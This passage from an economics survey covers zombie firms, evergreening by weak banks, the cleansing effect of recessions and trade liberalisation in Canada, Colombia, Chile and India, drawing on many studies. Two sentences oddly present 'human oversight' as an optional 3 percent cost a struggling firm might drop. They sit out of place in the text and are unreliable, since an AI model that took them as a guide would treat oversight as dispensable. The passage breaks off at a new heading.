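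*The Walking Dead?* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2017), a study for the OECD, defines a zombie as a firm that is at least ten years old and has had interest cover (operating profit divided by the interest bill) below one for three years in a row. The age limit excludes start-ups that have not yet had time to make a profit.

*Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), dropped the age limit and added a test based on stock market value. It classifies a listed firm as a zombie if, for two years, its interest cover is below one and its Tobin's q is below its industry's median. Tobin's q is the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them, so a low value means that investors expect little from the firm.

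Suppose Orchard, a listed bakery chain founded 12 years ago, owes its bank $10 million, half of it short-term. It makes an operating profit of $300,000 every year. With prime rates of 3 percent for short loans and 4 percent for long ones, its minimum interest is $350,000 a year.

| Definition | Bank charges 2 percent | Bank charges 5 percent | Bank charges 5 percent, investors expect a recovery |
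|---|---|---|---|
| Interest below the minimum | zombie | not a zombie | not a zombie |
| Ten years old, interest cover below one for three years | not a zombie | zombie | zombie |
| Interest cover below one and low Tobin's q for two years | not a zombie | zombie | not a zombie |

Orchard's ovens, staff and sales are the same in every column. At 2 percent it owes $200,000 in interest and can cover that 1.5 times, so the bank's help keeps it from meeting the second and third definitions. At 5 percent it owes $500,000, which it can't cover, but it no longer gets a visible subsidy. The bank may still be keeping it open by lending it the money to pay the interest, which Caballero and colleagues acknowledge their method would miss.

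The definitions also give different results for real firms. In *Zombie Lending to U.S. Firms*, Favara, Minoiu and Perez-Orive (2024) studied US companies that borrow from large banks, using one definition based on balance sheets and another based on subsidised credit. Only a handful of firms met both.

### Why a weak bank renews a bad loan

Japanese stock prices fell by about 60 percent in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Many firms could no longer repay their loans, and the land they had pledged no longer covered the debt. The banks also had to meet international rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

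Suppose a bank has $90 million of capital, the rules require $80 million, and a builder who owes it $30 million cannot pay. If the bank classifies the loan as at risk, it must usually set aside 70 percent of it, or $21 million, which leaves its capital below the minimum at $69 million. If it cuts the builder's interest rate instead, the restructured loan moves to a milder category that requires reserves of at most 15 percent, or $4.5 million, and the bank stays above the minimum. Giving up three percentage points of interest costs it only $900,000 a year, and in the meantime the builder might recover or the government might step in. Economists call this practice evergreening. A bank with $120 million of capital could take the whole loss and still meet the rules, so it has much less reason to avoid classifying the loan as at risk.

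Japanese banks also faced public criticism if they cut off borrowers during a slump, and the government pressed them to lend more to smaller firms. Caballero and colleagues searched newspapers from 1990 to 2004 and found 120 rescues with terms described in the articles. Banks forgave debt in 44 of them and lowered interest in 36, but made new loans in only 19. They also cite Peek and Rosengren, who found that a failing firm's main bank was more likely than other banks to keep lending to it, especially when the bank was weak.

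Lenders may also have motives other than weak capital. Favara and colleagues summarise some newer theories in which a lender with a lot of money in one firm offers it cheap credit to make repayment more likely, regardless of the lender's own strength. Acharya, Lenzu and Wang model the role of policy in *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps*. In their model, lower interest rates are enough to restore efficient lending after a small shock, but a large shock also requires leniency towards banks. If the support is too generous, weak banks end up financing the least productive firms.

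### How many zombies there are

Caballero and colleagues estimate that between 5 and 15 percent of listed Japanese firms received subsidised credit in the years up to 1993. By the early 2000s the share was about 30 percent, and these zombies held about 15 percent of listed firms' assets. Their share of assets rose from 3 to 10 percent in manufacturing but from 4 to 20 percent in construction. Manufacturers had to compete with foreign firms, so keeping a weak one open would have taken a much larger subsidy. Foreign buyers took over several troubled carmakers instead.

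Caballero and colleagues also cite two studies of Japan in this period, which found that in many industries the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived. Selection in some Japanese industries therefore seems to have favoured less productive firms, whereas most of the evidence from other countries shows it weakly favouring more productive ones.

Adalet McGowan and colleagues found that zombies were 6 percent of Italian firms in 2013 but held 19 percent of the capital and 10 percent of the jobs in their sample. In Europe, the zombie share of firms was highest in Spain, at 10 percent, and lowest in France, at 2 percent. In Britain, zombies held about 7.5 percent of capital. Zombies' share of capital rose between 2007 and 2013 in Italy, Spain, South Korea and Sweden. Larger and older firms were more likely to be zombies, perhaps because governments and banks are more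 reluctant to let them fail.

Banerjee and Hofmann's figures cover nearly 32,000 listed firms in 14 rich countries. The share of zombies rose from about 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017, but these firms had only 5 percent of employment and 8 percent of capital. In 2017 the share was around 30 percent in Australia and Canada, near 20 percent in Britain and the United States, above 12 percent in the euro area and about 3 percent in Japan. These differences partly reflect the size of listed firms, since small ones are more often zombies. Half of the listed firms in the four English-speaking countries were small or medium-sized, compared with 15 percent in Japan. Mining and other commodity firms account for more than two thirds of the Australian and Canadian zombies.

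Japan's low figure partly reflects a real improvement, because the share of zombie firms fell after the country cleaned up and recapitalised its banks in the 2000s. But fewer Japanese firms tend to count as zombies when the definition is based on profit rather than cheap credit. The figures also leave out unlisted firms, among which the Bank of Japan has reported a rise in borrowers with low returns.

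### How long they last

Each year, a zombie in Banerjee and Hofmann's data had a 9 percent chance of exit, compared with 4 percent for other firms. These exits include mergers and takeovers, so the closure rates are lower. The zombies' TFP was roughly half that of other firms, a gap of about 69 log points. On average, then, the annual exit rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher for each 10 log points of lower TFP. Cooper and colleagues estimated 0.6 to 0.8 points for US factories. The estimates may agree partly by luck, since zombies are also smaller and deeper in debt, but they suggest that even the weakest listed firms do not close much faster than the factory data would predict.

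Half of the zombies were gone after 12 years, compared with 15 years for other firms. At a constant exit rate of 9 percent a year, half would have gone in just over seven years. It probably took longer because many zombies recovered and their risk of exit then fell. The median time as a zombie was seven years. The chance that a zombie would still be one a year later rose from about 70 percent in the late 1980s to 85 percent in 2017. If the chance remains constant from year to year, that increase lengthens the average time as a zombie from a little over three years to nearly seven.

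Of the 12,727 cases since the mid-1980s, 8,060 ended in recovery and 2,955 in exit, and the rest were still zombies in 2017. A firm counts as recovered after two years in which either its interest cover is above one or its Tobin's q is above the industry median, so a higher share price can be enough. Recovered firms remained less productive than firms that had never been zombies. In 2017 they had a 17 percent chance of relapsing within a year, up from 5 percent in 2005, while a firm that had never been a zombie had about a 3 percent chance of becoming one.

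Still, recoveries outnumbered exits by almost three to one, and a small cut in costs can be enough for a firm to recover. If Orchard sells $10 million of bread a year, it spends $9.7 million before interest. Cutting that spending by 3 percent would raise its profit before interest from $300,000 to $591,000, enough to cover an interest bill of $500,000. An indebted firm with thin margins may therefore have to choose between dropping a practice that adds 3 percent to its costs, such as human oversight, and relying on its bank to tolerate missed interest payments.

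### Why the United States looks different

In *U.S. Zombie Firms*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Favara, Minoiu and Perez-Orive (2021) classified about 10 percent of listed US firms and 5 percent of private ones as zombies between 2015 and 2019. They counted firms as zombies only if they had interest cover below one, above-median debt and three years of falling sales. Without the sales condition, their shares are similar to those in other studies, so the definition explains much of the difference from Banerjee and Hofmann's results. In their 2024 study, zombies were 2 to 6.5 percent of firms that borrow from large banks, depending on the year and definition.

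They also found that most listed zombies had been zombies for less than five years, and none for more than eight. This is consistent with the BIS median of seven years, because the American figure counts only the years up to 2019 for firms that were zombies then, not their full time as zombies. Banerjee and Hofmann also keep the label on a firm until it has had two good years, which lengthens the spells they measure.

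The two teams disagree more seriously about credit. Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombies paid about the same interest as healthier firms despite being riskier, which they interpret as a subsidy. The other team found that banks in the United States charged zombies 2.1 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 1.4 points for other firms, and demanded more collateral from zombies.

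For a stronger test, Favara and colleagues used the oil price collapse of 2014 and 2015, which hurt oil companies for reasons unrelated to their banks. They compared oil firms already in distress with other firms, before and after the collapse. Banks cut their lending to the distressed oil firms by about 13 percent and raised their interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. Banks with little spare capital cut lending by 21 percent, compared with 8 percent for strong banks, which is the opposite of what happened in Japan.

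Lenders that are not banks, such as investment funds, partly filled the gap with larger or cheaper loans. Zombies were still twice as likely to file for bankruptcy as distressed but viable firms. A filing forces a settlement with creditors but does not necessarily close the firm. Favara and colleagues suggest that efficient bankruptcy courts give lenders less reason to evergreen. *Fear the walking dead*, an OECD working paper, also supports the idea that law matters, finding that lower barriers to exit and restructuring made zombies more likely to exit and helped the most productive of them to restructure.

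The American data leave out loans below $1 million and loans from small banks, so they reveal little about the smallest firms.

### Whether zombies hold back healthy firms

A zombie that stays open keeps its customers and workers. According to Caballero and colleagues, this lowers prices and raises wages for the rest of the industry, so healthy firms earn less and fewer new ones enter. They found that healthy Japanese firms invested and hired less in industries where zombies held more of the assets. In wholesale trade, the typical healthy firm would have invested an extra 43 percent of its capital over ten years if the zombie share had stayed at its earlier level. That figure may include effects of the slump. When they counted only how much worse healthy firms did relative to zombies in the same industry, the loss was 17 percent. The same test on US firms between 1995 and 2004 showed no effect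 on investment.

Adalet McGowan and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine countries and estimated how much zombies weaken the responsiveness of firms' capital growth to productivity. In an industry with 5 percent of its capital in zombies, a firm with a TFP advantage of 10 log points expanded its capital about 0.7 percentage points faster per year. With 19 percent in zombies, the Italian level, it expanded only about 0.5 points faster. They calculate that if the zombie share had stayed at its level before the financial crisis, reallocation would have left TFP in 2013 about 0.7 percent higher in Italy and 1 percent higher in Spain.

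Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020), in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending*, argue that comparisons of this kind can appear to show spillovers where none exist. Suppose five bakeries have profit margins of −6, 2, 4, 4 and 6 percent, and those that lose money count as zombies. The one zombie is 10 points behind the healthy average of 4. A slump then cuts every margin by 3 points, to −9, −1, 1, 1 and 3. There are now two zombies, with an average of −5, and the healthy average is 1.7. The zombie share has doubled and the healthy bakeries' lead has shrunk to 6.7 points, as if zombies had hurt them, but no bakery affected another. Comparing firms within one industry and year does not remove the problem, because the narrowing happens inside the industry.

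Caballero and colleagues define zombies by their interest payments instead of their performance, so the objection applies less clearly to them, though Schivardi and colleagues argue that performance often enters such definitions implicitly. Adalet McGowan and colleagues also point out that healthy firms' lead in productivity grew where there were more zombies, and they see no reason why a downturn would cause that. But in the Japanese data, this result disappears once Caballero and colleagues allow for permanent differences between firms, while the effects on investment and hiring remain.

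The size of some estimates is another reason for doubt. Banerjee and Hofmann calculate that each percentage-point rise in the zombie share lowers a country's productivity growth by about 0.1 points in the long run. If taken literally, the rise from 4 to 15 percent would have reduced rich countries' annual growth by about 1.1 points, as much as the entire slowdown in the OECD's potential growth since the late 1990s.

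Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) found that zombies in Italy were more likely to survive where banks were short of capital, but that healthy firms there grew no more slowly. Lending to the weakest firms during the recession also seems to have protected their suppliers and local demand. In *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation?*, Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that zombie lending weakened competition and that firms applied for fewer patents, particularly in high-tech industries. The evidence that weak banks keep weak firms alive is therefore stronger than the evidence that this slows their rivals' growth.

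### Interest rates and exit

Low interest rates make it easier for a weak firm to pay its lenders and cheaper for lenders to wait. Banerjee and Hofmann's *The rise of zombie firms* (2018) found that lower rates tend to raise the share of zombies. Their later study found that rates contributed significantly to the increase in that share since the early 2000s in industries that rely on outside finance.

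Central banks raised rates steeply from 2022, after the data in all of these studies end. By the same reasoning, higher rates should push more weak firms out, but they also cause some firms to be classified as zombies even though they are no less productive than before. With its profit of $300,000, Orchard can cover the interest on its $10 million debt at 2.5 percent but not at 3.5 percent. A firm with a fixed-rate loan pays the higher rate only when the loan is renewed, so the effect on exits can take years to appear.

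Higher rates also do not necessarily remove the least efficient firms first. Among Banerjee and Hofmann's zombies, those that exited had average TFP about a fifth higher than those that stayed. The exiting firms also had more debt, at 29 percent of assets against 21 percent, and larger interest bills. Across all firms, higher productivity reduced the risk of exit, but among zombies debt seems to have mattered more than productivity.

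## Recessions: whether downturns clear out weak firms

In a recession, customers buy less and lenders become more cautious, so firms that were barely surviving may have to close. Economists have long disagreed about whether this speeds up selection. If most of the firms that close are inefficient, a few bad years could remove as many inefficient firms as a much longer normal period. But a recession can also close firms because they are young, in debt or in the wrong industry, in which case closures rise without selection becoming stricter.

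### The cleansing hypothesis

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw recessions as forms of "something which has to be done, namely, adjustment to previous economic change" (quoted in LSE Business Review's *The 'cleansing effect' of recessions*, 2017). On this view, recessions drive out outdated products and techniques and free workers and capital for better uses.

In Caballero and Hammour's model (*The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, 1994), new plants have the latest technology and older ones fall behind, so the oldest are the first to become unprofitable when demand drops. But an industry can also shrink by opening fewer new plants, which shields the old ones from the fall in demand.

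Suppose a town has ten bakeries of equal size. Each year one opens with the newest ovens and the oldest closes. Demand then falls by a tenth, leaving room for nine. Either the new bakery opens and the two oldest close, or nobody opens and only the oldest closes. If opening a bakery costs the same in a slump as in a boom, newcomers wait and the second-oldest bakery survives. If opening becomes cheaper in a slump because builders and oven makers have time to spare, some newcomers go ahead and more old bakeries close. How many weak firms a recession clears out therefore depends on both the fall in demand and the change in the cost of opening.

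Cleansing should raise productivity in recessions, but output per worker usually falls. Ouyang (2005) notes that Caballero and Hammour recognised this problem. The fall doesn't rule out cleansing, because a bakery that keeps its staff through a slump bakes fewer loaves per worker, and this can hide the gain from weaker bakeries closing.

In *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, Caballero and Hammour used theory and evidence on job flows to find that recessions reduce the total amount of restructuring, even though liquidations are concentrated in them. A burst of closures during a recession therefore does not necessarily mean more restructuring overall.

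### Credit, learning and the wrong closures

Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2014), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, summarise two theories about credit that differ on which firms a recession removes. In Gadi Barlevy's model, recessions clear out less productive firms when firms can borrow freely, but credit constraints can reverse the effect because the most productive firms are the most likely to be constrained. A bakery that has borrowed heavily to buy excellent ovens may close when its bank stops lending, while an inefficient bakery with no debt stays open. Barlevy has also argued that recessions can have a "sullying" effect by leaving workers in jobs that suit them badly.

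Osotimehin and Pappadà agree that credit problems distort which firms exit, but in their model the distortion does not reverse the cleansing. Productive firms can survive with less wealth and are more likely to have good results in future. They set the model's parameters to match US exit rates, productivity gaps and credit frictions. According to LSE Business Review, cleansing was weaker after a financial shock but did not disappear.

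The two theories differ mainly on whether productive firms are more or less exposed than unproductive ones to a loss of credit. Banerjee and Hofmann's results for listed companies partly fit both, because higher productivity lowered the risk of exit for firms in general but not for zombie firms.

Ouyang proposed a different problem, called scarring. Nobody knows at first whether a new firm is good, and a recession can close it before its owner finds out. Suppose 100 bakeries open and half are good. Each year, a quarter of the owners who are still unsure discover which kind they have. If unsure owners normally give up after five years, the owners of 38 of the 50 good bakeries find out in time. If a recession makes unsure owners give up after two years, only 22 do. The 16 additional good bakeries that close look no better than the bad ones at the time, so the loss appears only later, when the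 industry has fewer good firms than it would have had.

### American factories from 1981 to 2010

Foster and colleagues tested whether US recessions strengthen the link between productivity and survival. They began with jobs across the private sector. In the years before 2008 when employment fell, lower job creation accounted for 21 percent of the net loss and higher job destruction for the rest. After 2007, lower job creation accounted for 61 percent.

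Comparisons between states show the same change. In earlier downturns, each percentage-point rise in a state's unemployment rate went with a rise of about 0.6 points in job reallocation. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, it went with a fall of about 0.2 points. Job reallocation was 35 percent in 1983 and 28 percent in 2009, although part of that difference comes from the long decline in reallocation. In the bakery example, far more of the adjustment after 2007 came from bakeries that never opened than in earlier downturns.

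To see which producers closed, Foster and colleagues used 2.2 million yearly records of factories. They measured each factory's revenue TFP relative to its industry's average that year, then followed its employment until the next March. For downturns before the Great Recession, their estimate of the chance of closing within a year is:

Chance of closing = −(0.060 + 0.927 × u) × TFP + 0.497 × u + effects of size, state and year

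TFP is in natural logarithms, and u is the rise in the state's unemployment rate, so a rise of 3 percentage points is 0.03. If cleansing occurs, the number multiplying u inside the brackets should be positive, because low productivity then matters more when unemployment rises. For the Great Recession, the estimate becomes:

Chance of closing = −(0.078 − 0.539 × u) × TFP + 2.078 × u + effects of size, state and year

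The sign inside the brackets has changed. The table compares factories one standard deviation (36 log points) above and below their industry's average. The calculations use a closure rate of 8 percent for average factories in an ordinary year, as in the data as a whole, and a 3 percentage point rise in unemployment in a sharp downturn.

| | Ordinary year | Sharp downturn before the Great Recession | Sharp downturn in the Great Recession |
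|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive factory: chance of closing, percent | 10.2 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| More productive factory: chance of closing, percent | 5.8 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| More productive factory's lead in yearly job growth, percentage points | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Gain in industry productivity from reallocation, log points | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

In earlier downturns, the less productive factory's risk of closing rose by 2.5 percentage points and the more productive one's by half a point. In the Great Recession, both risks rose by about 6 points. The gap between them was therefore about as large as in an ordinary year, but the less productive factory was only 1.4 times as likely to close as the more productive one, compared with twice as likely in earlier sharp downturns.

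The last row comes from a calculation that holds each factory's productivity fixed and changes only its share of employment. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are large compared with those in the growth accounts, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the levels.

Most of the extra selection in earlier downturns occurred among young firms. In an ordinary year, the more productive factories of firms less than five years old grew 17 percentage points faster than the less productive ones. This gap rose to more than 25 points in a sharp downturn before the Great Recession, but to only 21 points during the Great Recession. For factories of older firms, the gap was about 10 points in ordinary years and changed much less in downturns. The estimates for young firms in the Great Recession are imprecise because they rely on a small part of the sample.

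For all factories together, the change in the Great Recession is statistically significant for closures and borderline for growth. The results are similar without the severe recession of 1981–83. Foster and colleagues also checked whether some factories looked unproductive only because they were idle. They used energy consumption relative to equipment to gauge how busy each factory was, and the results held. The version that Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger published in 2016 has the same conclusions.

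The study does not establish why the Great Recession was different. The financial collapse is the leading explanation, because it probably hit young firms hardest, and both credit theories predict weaker cleansing when lending falls sharply. Foster and colleagues also cite a study of Colombia in which credit shortages distorted exit as Barlevy's model predicts. But the Great Recession is a single case, and US firms' responsiveness to productivity had already been declining for years, so credit may not be the whole explanation.

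In France, reallocation considerably softened the fall in productivity between 2008 and 2011, according to DG Trésor's *The contribution of creative destruction to productivity growth in France* (2020). Reallocation here includes jobs moving between surviving firms as well as firm entry and exit, so the result does not show that French closures were especially concentrated among less productive firms.

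### Japan's reversed selection

Japan in the 1990s is the best-known case of a downturn driving out more productive firms. Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota (2003), in *Does Natural Selection Mechanism Still Work in Severe Recessions?*, used a government survey to follow Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998. During the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, firms with high TFP exited while firms with low TFP survived. This occurred mainly among new entrants and contributed substantially to the fall in Japan's TFP after 1996. The pattern fits the theories of both Barlevy and Ouyang, since young firms have little wealth of their own and no long record to show a lender. Meanwhile, weak banks were keeping some of their older borrowers in business.

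More recent evidence suggests that the recession was not the only cause. In *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026) studied about 237,000 Japanese firms a year between 1999 and 2020. They found that exit lowered productivity growth in all four periods they examined, including the 2015–2019 expansion. The team's earlier work found the same problem among factories in the late 1980s, before the crisis began.

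They also distinguished between closures, bankruptcies and mergers. Compared with similar survivors, TFP was about 5 to 7 percent lower in firms that closed, 2 to 3 percent lower in firms that went bankrupt, and 6 to 8 percent higher in firms that disappeared through mergers. Mergers accounted for about half of exit's negative contribution in most periods. Nishimura and colleagues' result might therefore look less perverse if some of the efficient firms that left had been bought.

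Closures and bankruptcies also lowered measured productivity growth, so mergers are only part of the explanation. This could happen even though the typical closing firm was weak. Suppose five bakeries close. Four are each 10 percent less productive than average and have 1 percent of the market each. The fifth is 15 percent more productive than average and has 5 percent of the market. The closing bakeries are on average 5 percent less productive than the industry, but losing the large one lowers industry productivity by more than losing the other four raises it. Fukao and colleagues think the closure of a few large, productive firms probably had this effect in Japan.

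Credit reallocation between Japanese firms was also lower in recessions than in expansions, according to *The Extent and Efficiency of Credit Reallocation during Economic Downturns* (Sakai and Uesugi, 2021), which covers more than 30 years of data. This was because new lending fell, much as a fall in job creation reduced US job reallocation after 2007.

### The pandemic

Firms lost an enormous amount of sales in the 2020 recession but also received enormous public support, and in France the support affected closures more than the lost sales did. Cros, Epaulard and Martin (2021) report in *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?* that 36 percent fewer French firms filed for bankruptcy in 2020 than in 2019. According to Guerini, Nesta, Ragot and colleagues (2024), liquidations fell by half and stayed low well into 2022.

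The firms that did fail were much like those that fail in other years. Cros and colleagues found that debt, cash holdings and productivity predicted failure in 2020 as they had before, and that zombies were still more likely to fail than other firms. An earlier version of their study used card payments to measure how much business each sector had lost. These losses did little to predict which firms went bankrupt, because public support had absorbed most of the shock. Cros and colleagues conclude that selection was much reduced but not distorted, and call the result partial hibernation.

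Selection slows if failure rates fall by the same proportion among weak and strong firms. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 weak firms and 10 of every 1,000 strong ones normally fail in a year. If both numbers drop by 36 percent, to about 19 and 6, weak firms are still three times as likely to fail. But the difference between the two groups falls from 20 firms per 1,000 to 13, so failures change the mix of firms about a third more slowly.

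In Portugal, more productive firms kept more of their workers, but exit did not rise among less productive ones. The more productive firms were also less likely to take government support, so aid went disproportionately to firms that a recession might otherwise have forced out. *Productivity and Firm Exit during the COVID-19 Crisis*, a World Bank study of 31 economies, found that less productive firms were more likely to close permanently. This is consistent with cleansing, but less productive firms also close more often in ordinary years, so the gap in closure rates would have to be wider than usual to show cleansing.

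If support only postponed closures, many weak firms should have failed once it ended. If it kept sound firms open during a temporary loss of sales, many of them should have recovered. The French figures don't show which happened, because liquidations were still unusually low two years after the crisis began.

### Why recessions do not isolate a cost disadvantage

A recession changes demand, credit and government policy at the same time. A factory that makes window frames may close because people have stopped building houses, because its bank is in trouble, or because its costs are too high. The mix of these influences differed in 1983, 1997, 2009 and 2020, and so did the link between productivity and closure. None of these episodes shows what would have happened to a firm with costs 5 or 10 percent above its rivals' if nothing else had changed.

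The US estimates suggest that recessions add little to the extra risk of closing that comes with a modest productivity disadvantage. In an ordinary year, a factory 10 log points behind its industry is 0.6 percentage points more likely to close than an average one, much as Cooper and colleagues found. In a sharp downturn before the Great Recession, the gap was 0.9 points. A decade with two such years would therefore add about 6.6 points to the factory's risk of closing, compared with 6.0 in a decade without them. The downturn itself raised the risk more. In a state where unemployment rose by 3 points, an average factory's yearly risk of closing rose by 1.5 points in earlier downturns and by 6 in the Great Recession.

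Recessions could have a larger effect through conversion, where surviving firms change their methods, but none of these studies measures this. In the model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, firms put off changing their methods because the disruption would lose them profitable sales. In a slump they have fewer such sales to lose, and an owner short of cash has more reason to cut costs. A firm might therefore survive a recession but stop paying for human oversight during it.

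## Trade reforms as natural experiments in tougher competition

According to Syverson, more productive firms are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. To test whether tougher competition strengthens this link, researchers need cases in which competition increased for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves. Tariff cuts come closer to this than recessions do. A 10 percent tariff raises the price of a $100 import to $110, so removing it affects a domestic producer much as a 9 percent price cut by its foreign rivals would. Governments that reform their tariffs usually cut some far more than others, so researchers can compare the industries with deep cuts to the rest.

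The comparison is valid only if the two groups of industries would have continued on their earlier paths without the tariff cuts. That assumption fails if another reform hit the same industries at the same time, or if industries won high tariffs because they were about to decline. Firms also must not have expected the cuts, because weak ones might have closed before the cuts took effect. A comparison between industries also misses anything that affects all of them, such as a rise in wages. Tariff cuts also make imported parts cheaper and, under a reciprocal agreement, open foreign markets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tougher competition.

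### Canada after 1989

The free trade agreement between Canada and the United States took effect on 1 January 1989 and cut tariffs in yearly steps. It was not part of a wider package of reforms or a response to a crisis. Canadian firms could hardly have counted on it, because the government fought an election over the agreement shortly before it became law, and pollsters expected the government to lose.

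Trefler (2004), in *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, compared 213 Canadian manufacturing industries. Canada's average tariff on American goods was only 8.1 percent in 1988, but a quarter of the industries had tariffs above 10 percent. In simplified form, his equation is:

Change in yearly growth = constant + a × Canadian tariff cut + b × US tariff cut + c × change in the same industry's growth in the United States + d × effect of business conditions

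The change is an industry's growth in 1988–96 minus its growth in 1980–86, so a decline that was already under way is not attributed to free trade. The American term captures shocks common to both countries, such as a rise in oil prices. Both periods begin just before a recession and end in a recovery.

The table shows the estimated effects of Canada's own tariff cuts on the third of industries where the cuts were deepest, averaging 10 percentage points.

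| Effect by 1996, in percent | Whole industry | Plants open throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −12 | −12 |
| Output per hour worked | +15 | +8 |

Plants that stayed open lost as large a share of their jobs as their industries did, and Trefler infers that most of the job losses came from plants shrinking. Output per hour rose about twice as much in the whole industry as in the plants that stayed open, which suggests that roughly half of the gain came from business moving to more productive plants. His data could not track openings and closures, so he could not tell how much of this shift came from weak plants closing and how much from them shrinking. The estimate of half is also uncertain, because both productivity estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points and the plants he followed were larger than average.

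The 15 percent gain may also overstate the improvement in efficiency. The Canadian survey did not record equipment, so Trefler had to use labour productivity. Earnings rose by about 5 percent in the same industries, perhaps because the less experienced workers had left. If that increase came entirely from a better workforce, the productivity gain was 10 percent rather than 15.

The 2001 working-paper version of *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* reports that in industries with large tariff cuts, the number of plants and total output both fell by about 10 percent and employment fell by 15 percent. Output per plant therefore hardly changed, while workers per plant fell by about 6 percent. The drop in the number of plants was spread over eight years, or 1.3 percent a year, and part of it came from fewer plants opening. Lileeva (2008), who tracked closures, estimated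 that the tariff cuts raised exit rates by at most 16 percent, which would raise a yearly rate of 7 percent to about 8 percent. All the additional closures were among plants that did not export.

The American tariff cuts worked differently, by opening a larger market to Canadian plants. In the Canadian industries that gained most from the cuts, output per hour rose by 14 percent within plants. Exporters also sold more at home, taking sales from Canadian plants that did not export. Lileeva and Trefler (2010) found that plants that began exporting because of the cuts became about 15 percent more productive, and that new exporters were more likely than other plants to adopt new production methods. The new exporters invested because the larger market made it worthwhile, so their gains are not evidence that the threat of closure forces firms to improve.

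Trefler estimates total job losses at 5 percent of manufacturing employment, or about 100,000 jobs. The losses were probably temporary for the country as a whole, since manufacturing employment was 9 percent higher in April 2002 than in April 1988. Kovak and Morrow, in *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, followed individual workers from 1984 to 2004. Those who started in industries with deeper Canadian tariff cuts were more likely to be laid off by large firms, but their total earnings over the long run were hardly lower.

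### Colombia: a direct test of selection

Exit can rise after a tariff cut, as in a recession, without selection becoming stricter. In *Trade and market selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2013) tested whether lower tariffs in Colombia made plant closure depend more on productivity. The country's average effective tariff, which accounts for tariffs on an industry's inputs as well as its products, fell from about 76 percent before 1992 to about 30 percent afterwards. Tariffs also became much more similar across industries. Very unequal protection can weaken selection because an inefficient plant may survive if its industry has a high tariff.

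The Colombian manufacturing survey records the prices of each plant's products and materials, so Eslava and colleagues could measure physical productivity. They estimated each plant's yearly chance of closing between 1985 and 1998 from an equation that, leaving out some terms, is:

Chance of closing = F(a × productivity + b × tariff + c × productivity × tariff + effects of demand, input prices, industry and other reforms)

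F converts the sum into a probability. The term with c allows productivity to matter more when the tariff is low. Colombia was also reforming its banks, taxes and labour laws in these years, so the equation includes an index of those reforms and allows the effect of productivity to vary with it too. The productivity figure is from the year before the plant's last full year, so that plants already winding down distort the result less.

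| Change in the yearly chance of closing, in percentage points | Tariff of 60 percent | Tariff of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical productivity 10 log points higher | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Demand 10 log points higher | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Price of materials 10 log points higher | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| Revenue productivity 10 log points higher (separate estimate) | −0.29 | −0.31 |

The effect of physical productivity on exit is more than a third stronger at the lower tariff. Higher material prices also raise the risk of exit by more, which is close to a direct measure of how competition affects firms with a cost disadvantage. The change in the effect of revenue productivity is too small to distinguish from chance, so a study based on sales would have missed the improvement in selection.

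Even the stronger effect is small. About 8 percent of Colombian plants closed each year, and after the reform a plant 10 log points less efficient than its rivals was 0.2 percentage points more likely to close. That is about a third of Cooper and colleagues' estimate for American factories, though their estimate also reflects demand. Cutting the tariff from 60 to 20 percent also raised the risk for all plants, by an estimated 0.8 points or so for an average plant. This implies that roughly nine in ten of the closures after such a cut would have happened anyway.

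Small differences in exit can still matter for productivity over several years. Eslava and colleagues simulated the industry with the old and new tariffs and found that better selection raised average productivity by 2.1 log points over five years. The reform was also associated with a productivity gain of about 3 log points within plants, and the more productive plants gained market share. The survey covers only plants with at least ten employees, so some plants that appear to have closed had just shrunk below that size.

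### Chile and India

Chile opened its economy earlier and more drastically, replacing tariffs that averaged around 100 percent with a uniform rate of 10 percent between 1974 and 1979. Pavcnik (2002), in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, followed manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1986. She found that productivity rose 3 to 10 percent more in plants whose industries faced imports than in plants whose products few countries trade.

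Aggregate productivity in Chilean manufacturing rose by about 19 percent. Of this, 6.6 percentage points came from a higher unweighted average across plants and 12.7 from the larger market shares of productive plants. This is an Olley-Pakes decomposition, so the 6.6 points include some of the effect of exit as well as improvement within plants. Plants that closed were about 8 percent less productive than those that survived.

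About 35 percent of the Chilean plants open in 1979 had closed by 1986, or 6 percent a year. That is no faster than the ordinary rate that Bernard and Jensen found in American manufacturing, and it includes the effects of a severe recession in 1982 and 1983. Since the data begin when the tariff cuts were nearly complete, they cannot show how much exit had increased or how many plants had already closed.

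In India, more of the productivity gain came from within firms. A balance-of-payments crisis in 1991 led the government to accept an IMF-backed reform programme, leaving firms little time to lobby over individual tariffs. In *Trade Liberalization and Firm Productivity*, Topalova and Khandelwal (2011) found that firms became more productive when tariffs on their products fell, but that cutting tariffs on their inputs had a larger effect. Much of the improvement therefore came from better or cheaper materials and parts, rather than from pressure on managers. Their data cover mainly large firms and are poorly suited to measuring exit.

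Harrison, Martin and Nataraj (2013) used a broader survey of Indian factories in *Learning versus Stealing*. Shifts in market share were important in the first years after 1991, but improvement in average productivity accounted for most of the productivity growth between 1985 and 2004. A study covering only those first years could therefore have concluded that reallocation dominated. It is plausible that reallocation came first, because customers can switch suppliers within months, whereas a firm may need years to install machines and reorganise work.

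### Chinese imports and European firms

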